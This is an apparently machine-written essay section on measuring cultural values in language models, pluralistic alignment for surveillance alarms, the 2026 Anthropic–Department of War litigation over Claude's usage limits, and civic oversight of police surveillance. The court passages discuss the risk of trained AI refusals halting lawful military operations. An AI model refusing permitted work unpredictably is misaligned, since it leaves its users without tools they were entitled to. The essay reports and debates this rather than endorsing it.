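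Zhao and colleagues suggest letting users write their own lists of rules. A cat owner could then delete the rule about pets. But a user could also add a rule about neighbours she dislikes, who couldn't delete it.

### Comparing language models with world surveys

Differences in training may explain why three language models gave such different advice about the same doorbell videos. Nobody can read a model's values directly from the billions of numbers inside it, so researchers ask it survey questions and compare its answers with people's.

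An early example is the work of Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey, and put them to a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it:

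similarity = average over all questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of percentages)

Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when the two sets match and grows as they diverge. A model can't score well just by siding with the majority. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a question and the model always gives the majority's answer, the similarity is only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 (using base-2 logarithms).

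The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were not always close even to those. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians preferred the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of about 1%.

Asking the model how a Russian would answer moved its answers closer to Russian opinion overall but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians had chosen. Translating the questions into Russian did not make its answers more Russian. Durmus and colleagues think the model probably leans Western because it learned mostly from English text and from feedback from North Americans.

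### Training a model on a country's answers

If the feedback is the problem, developers could use feedback from other sources. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built a dataset for this purpose from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about facts or personal habits. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. Developers can use the resulting dilemmas, about 500,000 in all, to train a model to favour the preferred replies.

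The researchers trained separate versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version with the country's profile from a separate survey of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India) compared with the untrained model. Just telling the model the user's country reduced it by 6% at most.

In a blind comparison, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country about two-thirds of the time, although the result for Brazil alone could have been due to chance. The researchers picked the questions where the two models' scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

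The trained models were also far more alike than the countries they were supposed to represent, keeping only about 18% of the variation between those countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models' portrayals of different countries cluster near the middle of the scale. A supplier could therefore sell an "Indian" and a "Japanese" version of a security assistant that behave almost identically.

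A system that perfectly matched people's values would also reproduce their prejudices. PLURAL keeps the values in the World Values Survey as they are, including the view that men have more right to a job than women, and Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do about such views. The survey also asks people which groups they would not want as neighbours. A doorbell camera that reflected those answers would most often flag people from groups the neighbourhood already dislikes.

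### When the wording changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether such surveys measure a model's values at all. They gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and made changes that should not matter, such as reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A finding that a model's answers are closer to France's than to India's could therefore depend on which option came first.

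Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original study had made the model choose between two groups of people. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and when they removed it, the unequal preferences returned.

They conclude that the preferences came largely from the design of the test. That is a fair criticism of a study that claims to reveal a model's deep beliefs, but it is less reassuring for alarms, which usually work like the version of the test without a neutral option, since a camera system either wakes the householder or doesn't. A bias that appears only when a model has to choose could still affect every alert.

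Khan and colleagues do not consider these evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and later work supports part of the original finding. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on a standard map of the world's values. The other ten were in the half that emphasises self-expression over survival, where most Western countries lie.

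Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from wording and chance exceeded the differences between models. This makes it hard to tell one model from another, but it doesn't undermine the finding that they lean the same way as a group. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text alone explains the lean, because the Chinese models share it. However, all the questions were in English, which may have contributed.

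A model's general cultural lean doesn't predict its answer to a particular question. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, put the survey's question about having gay neighbours to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Its answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Dutch. Someone who knew only that language models tend to give Western answers would have guessed wrong. The question is rather close to the judgments a doorbell camera is used to make.

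The values a model expresses also depend on its role. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models everyday dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose the more liberal or secular option about 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting for a user. The models' ranking was more consistent across roles, topics and two languages than chance would produce, although some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places. Didenko and colleagues didn't test different wordings of the same dilemma. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) did reword its questions, and found that models' decisions in concrete scenarios were much more stable than their descriptions of their own values.

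A buyer would learn more by showing a model several hundred clips and recording which ones trigger an alert than by asking it for an opinion of strangers. The buyer should use the finished product's exact instructions, then repeat the test with small changes to their wording.

### An anthropologist's objection

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that better tests would still miss the main problem. She challenges three assumptions: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that those numbers capture what matters, and that a system should try to maximise them.

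Her argument against the first relies on an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A wink, a twitch and a parody of a wink are the same eyelid movement, and only someone who knows the people and the situation can tell them apart. Anthropologists call an account that includes this context "thick description". Picture labels usually leave this context out. She cites an example from Kate Crawford's study of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the current era of AI. A photograph of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic".

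The objection applies especially to home cameras. A man who stands by a door for ten minutes at night may have lost his keys, be waiting for a friend or be planning a burglary, and all three can look the same on video. Knowing what most people in his country think about strangers doesn't help to determine why he is there.

Her third point is that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas many values have a right amount. This is less convincing, because engineers can specify a right amount, for instance with a constraint on wrongful stops. Her model for understanding values is living with a community for one to three years, which she admits is impractical for someone configuring a camera. A shorter version might still be useful. Before adding "loitering" to the station's list, a member of staff could spend a few nights asking people on the concourse why they are standing there, and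 might learn that some are cleaners waiting for the first train home.

### Many values and one alarm

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI serve people with different values. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three versions: a model can show the range of reasonable views, adapt to the values of a particular person or group, or answer in the same proportions as a population would. For a question about religion or raising children, any of these may be better than one answer for the whole world.

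They work less well for alarms. Suppose a man stands outside a house for ten minutes after dark, and 40 of every 100 residents in the town would want their camera to alert them, while the other 60 wouldn't.

A model that shows the range of views could report that 40% of residents would be worried, but sending that report to the householder's phone at midnight would still raise the alarm. The report would be more useful to someone deciding in advance what the camera should do, or to a reviewer deciding whether to send an officer. Johnson wants evaluations of AI to report a spread of responses instead of one verdict, which is easier to do there because an evaluation doesn't have to end in an alert.

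Someone has to choose the group whose values a system adapts to, and the householder, the neighbours on the street and the town's residents might each give a different answer. At the station, the software would have to identify each passenger before applying that person's definition of "suspicious". Even then, the values of the person being watched might conflict with those of the person who feels threatened.

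If the cameras matched the population's spread of opinion, they would raise an alert about the man 40% of the time across the town, either at random or because each household had its own settings. If he stood outside ten such houses and each camera's response was independent of the others, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%, even though most people in the town think he is harmless. If every camera followed the majority, there would be no alerts.

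A householder could reply that she is entitled to her own worries, and that a message on her phone does the man no harm. That is reasonable if she only looks at the message, but much less so if the camera can call a security company or the police, because her settings then determine what happens to somebody else.

Disagreement among annotators can still be useful if it leads to a weaker response. *SmartHome-Bench* counted every disputed clip as abnormal, but a supplier could break ties differently for different events. A possible fall could raise the alarm, because the person on the floor is likely to benefit. If annotators disagree about a stranger, the system could send no alert, or only save a recording for the householder to check later. That choice is also a value judgement, and it would sometimes let a burglar get away.

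The householder can at least change the setting after a week of pointless alerts, but the man outside doesn't know what the setting is. If the camera responds to his clothes, he may never find out why the police keep asking him what he is doing there.

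## Who has the authority to set the limits

Someone has authority over a limit if other people ought to accept their decision even when they would have chosen differently. The maker of a home camera can choose its default settings, but that doesn't give it the right to decide how wary a householder should be of strangers. At least six groups could claim the authority to set limits on surveillance and weapons: the company that makes the system, the agency that buys it, the legislature, the courts, the people the system protects and the people it watches.

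Anthropic would not let a customer, the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), use its language model, Claude, for two purposes. The Department tried to exclude the company from military work, and the dispute went to court in 2026.

### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the Department use it for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person directing them. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.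 The limits were in force in July 2025, when the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

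Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Department's case against Anthropic, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

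Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the court thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war.

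The final rulings also favored opposite sides. Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September.

### Two courts, two laws

Much of the difference comes from the two laws Hegseth had used.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
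| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the first definition, because it had stated its restrictions openly and nobody had a reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but Congress had given that court alone the power to review designations under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, and in his view that counts as manipulation even if the company's intentions are noble.

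The judges also viewed the technology differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests each version before using it. Katsas focused on the future versions the Department will need, since Anthropic trains each one and could add new restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

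His concern is reasonable when applied to trained refusals. Testing can't cover every situation a soldier may face, so a model that passes the tests could still refuse an untested request. But the dispute was over two sentences in a contract. If the Department had broken those terms, Claude would have kept working and Anthropic could have sued. The government also conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, so the risk of unexpected refusals is a reason to test every supplier's models.

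The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the two laws don't explain why. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They disagreed partly because they were considering different measures. Lin's case included the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and the angry language in those measures made retaliation easier to prove. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Department's own supply chain.

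Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage". Ordonez (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes her view that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also worried that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records show which threats it had in mind.

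On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* predicts that the full court will probably take it. For now the Department can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

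Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Both cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that says no. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Department is free to choose another supplier.

### The supplier's argument

Amodei's emails and public statements amount to this argument:

1. Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended.
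2. AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.
3. A company may refuse to supply its product for a use that is unsafe or that the law fails to control.
4. Anthropic may therefore refuse these two uses.

The first premise is about reliability, which a maker should know about. If a lift company says a lift can't safely carry more than ten people, the building's owner would be foolish to insist on carrying any lawful number. But a later model may be reliable enough, and then the premise would no longer hold. The Department can also test reliability for itself, and might reasonably accept more risk than Anthropic would if the alternative was losing a battle.

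The second premise doesn't depend on how well Claude works. An agency might lawfully buy the location records of a million phones, and a model could use them to reconstruct each owner's daily life. A more accurate model would make this worse. But whether the law should allow it is a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no more right than anyone else to answer it for the country.

The conclusion needs only modest authority. A company that refuses to sell its product for a certain use is deciding what it will take part in, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Department from doing anything. It would have been closer to a veto if Claude had been the only model good enough for the job, or if every supplier had imposed the same terms.

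Michael alleges in a sworn statement that Anthropic wanted more than this. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders expected the Department to phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, a duty officer facing incoming missiles would have needed approval from a company executive, who would have been making a military decision. A fixed limit that both sides know beforehand avoids this problem but allows no exceptions.

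### The Department's argument

Hegseth and his supporters argue that limits should be set by people who are accountable to voters. Voters choose the president, the president appoints the Secretary, and both answer for what the armed forces do, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Congress and the courts already decide what is lawful, so on this view a supplier that forbids a lawful operation overrules people who have a better claim to decide. Thayer (2026) makes the case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a related point, writing that it "is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of using Claude (quoted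 in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

This is a good reason not to let a company run a war, but a weaker reason for allowing "any lawful use", because someone has to decide what is lawful. In practice that is usually the Department's own lawyers, often in secret. A woman who doesn't know that a model has read her messages can't ask a judge whether it was legal. The Department also writes some of the rules itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Department can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

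Accountability to voters also does little for people who can't vote. Anthropic's position has the same weakness, since the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans but let the Department use Claude for foreign intelligence. A family in Karachi has no say in American elections or contracts, and neither side proposed a limit on mass surveillance that would protect them.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the Department may insist on its terms and buy from someone else. It doesn't justify punishing a company that declines them. Katsas answers that contractors had built Claude into many of the Department's systems, and checking every use would have been slow and uncertain, so the Secretary could make "a clean break". That might justify removing Claude from those systems, but not Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

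### Leaving it to Congress

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks neither side should decide. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that a few powerful people negotiating contracts behind closed doors shouldn't determine how exposed Americans are to surveillance. These negotiations affect everyone's privacy, but almost none of the people affected take part. Congress represents those people and can bind both the Department and its suppliers, so it should pass a law.

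A law would also last longer than a company's voluntary limits. Anthropic could drop its two limits next year under a new chief executive or pressure from investors. A competitor could offer to work without them, and the contract would then go to the company least concerned about surveillance. A law removes that advantage because it applies to every supplier.

Congress may take years to act, and EFF says that until then the government shouldn't penalise a company for refusing. That seems right, because a refusal is easy to reverse if Congress later allows the use, whereas people can't get their privacy back once an agency has compiled a file on each of them. Delays in military work may also do irreversible harm, if soldiers die because they lacked a tool, so the argument is stronger for domestic surveillance than for weapons.

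### What OpenAI accepted

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. The deal's bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting sound like the limits Hegseth had just rejected.

The wording OpenAI published, though, allows all lawful purposes and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. Critics objected that a limit defined by existing law and policy adds little to them. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Department couldn't loosen the limit by changing its policy. In March the company announced a further clause barring the Department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it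 buys.

The word "intentionally" may exclude the case that worried Amodei. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find arms smugglers in purchased phone records, and the model builds profiles of 50,000 innocent people in the process. The Department could say that it never intended to watch them. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", although OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place.

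OpenAI's terms may still be easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The company keeps the models in the cloud, runs its own safety software there, and says that staff with security clearances stay involved. If so, it has some chance of noticing a breach, while Anthropic had stricter terms but couldn't see what the Department was doing. Outsiders can't judge either arrangement without knowing what the supplier would do if it noticed a breach, and whether it would tell anyone.

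### Approval by city councils

Some American cities and counties give the public a say before the police acquire surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these laws in 2016, and about two dozen cities and counties have followed. Before police can buy or use a technology, they must usually publish what it does, how they will use it and what harm it might cause. The elected council then holds a public hearing and votes. In most places the police must also report each year on how they have used the technology.

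These laws have changed some decisions. San Francisco's 2019 law also banned city departments from using face recognition. Oakland has a privacy commission of residents who examine each proposal and often have the police rewrite it before the council votes. Refusals seem to be much less common than approvals with conditions. Counting refusals would underestimate the laws' effect, because a police chief who expects to lose may never submit the proposal.

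Councils can also ignore their advisers. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board urged the city to reject a plan for about 500 streetlight cameras with number plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. The board had at least forced the police to explain the plan in public. Voters can weaken the process too. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. That was a democratic decision, but a year is long enough for the police to come to depend on a system and for its vendor to collect success stories.

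Police may also get around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers in New Orleans had received live face recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the city allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The council had voted on the police's own use of face recognition, but a private organisation was running the cameras.

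Approval works badly when the council doesn't know what it is approving. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's law in 2019 and found cases in which officials didn't recognise that technologies under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. Systems can also change after the vote. Bondank argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (2026) that Flock, which promised to read licence plates, has built surveillance that can track dissenters. A council that approved licence plate readers may get the new features in a software update. Approval should therefore cover specific functions and lapse when the vendor adds another.

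### Ethics committees and citizen panels

A council has many other things to do, so some police forces also ask a committee of specialists and residents for advice. West Midlands Police has had one since 2019. The committee reviews the force's data projects and publishes its papers. In 2020 those papers showed that a model for predicting serious violence had a coding error and was far less accurate than its developers had believed. The developers found the error themselves, but without the committee the public would probably not have heard about the failure.

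Advice has less effect when the police have already decided what to do. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, set five conditions for live face recognition, including that its benefits should outweigh any loss of public trust. The Metropolitan Police announced in January 2020 that it would begin using the technology regularly. The panel had no power to delay the cameras' use until someone had shown that the conditions were met.

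Suppliers have ethics committees too. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It paused the project within days, amid public criticism, and nine board members resigned. The members' public objections probably influenced the company more than their vote had, but resigning ended their role on the board.

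A citizen panel brings in people with no professional stake in the answer. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gathered 50 members of the public to hear evidence about face recognition and other biometrics and discuss it over several sessions. The panel asked for specific laws, independent oversight and minimum standards. The British government announced a specific law and a new watchdog in November 2026, but lawyers, regulators and campaigners had been asking for much the same things, so no one can say how much the panel contributed.

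Panels have one clear advantage over surveys. Many survey respondents have never considered the technology they are asked about, whereas panel members can ask an officer how many alerts were wrong and change their minds after hearing the answer. But the organiser still chooses the question and the witnesses. Panel members who hear only how to use the cameras well can't easily conclude that the police shouldn't use them.

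### When the people watched are a minority

All these bodies give larger groups more say in some way, which is a problem if one group gets most of the benefit and another most of the false alerts. In the South Wales phone scans, for example, ethnic minorities were 24% of the people scanned but about 7% of the population. If organisers picked a panel of 12 residents at random, there would be a 42% chance (0.93¹²) that it contained nobody from an ethnic minority. Ethnic minorities would get one seat if the panel matched the population and three if it matched the people scanned.

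Three members can tell the others what a stop feels like, which may change some minds, but they still lose a vote by nine to three. A veto would protect them from the majority, but it would also let three people block a search for a violent man whom everyone else wants found, perhaps including his victims in their own community. Members of a minority also disagree with each other. The NatCen survey suggests that many Black people, though fewer than half, aren't concerned about police face recognition.

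A power to delay seems better than a veto. The three members could require the police to publish the number of false alerts for each group, and to answer their objections in writing before the vote. The council could also set its approval to end automatically if one group's rate of wrongful stops passes a fixed limit. The majority would then have to vote again with the figures in front of it, without the minority having to reopen the question.

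Some of the people with the most experience of surveillance can't easily join a panel. A man on a watchlist may not want to introduce himself to a room that includes police officers, and an immigrant without papers would be taking a serious risk. Lawyers and community groups can speak for these people, but only as well as they know them. An organiser could also take anonymous evidence, or write to everyone the cameras had wrongly flagged and ask what happened.

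Courts don't decide cases by majority vote, so they are valuable to people who would lose one. Ed Bridges's case, and later Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's, led police to rewrite their rules. But courts can apply only existing law, and bringing a case costs money. People also have to know what the police did to them before they can sue, as Thompson knew that they had stopped him.

The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance hears mainly from the government, and the targets don't know they are being watched. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy in important cases. These lawyers have never met the people whose privacy they defend and can't tell them about the case.
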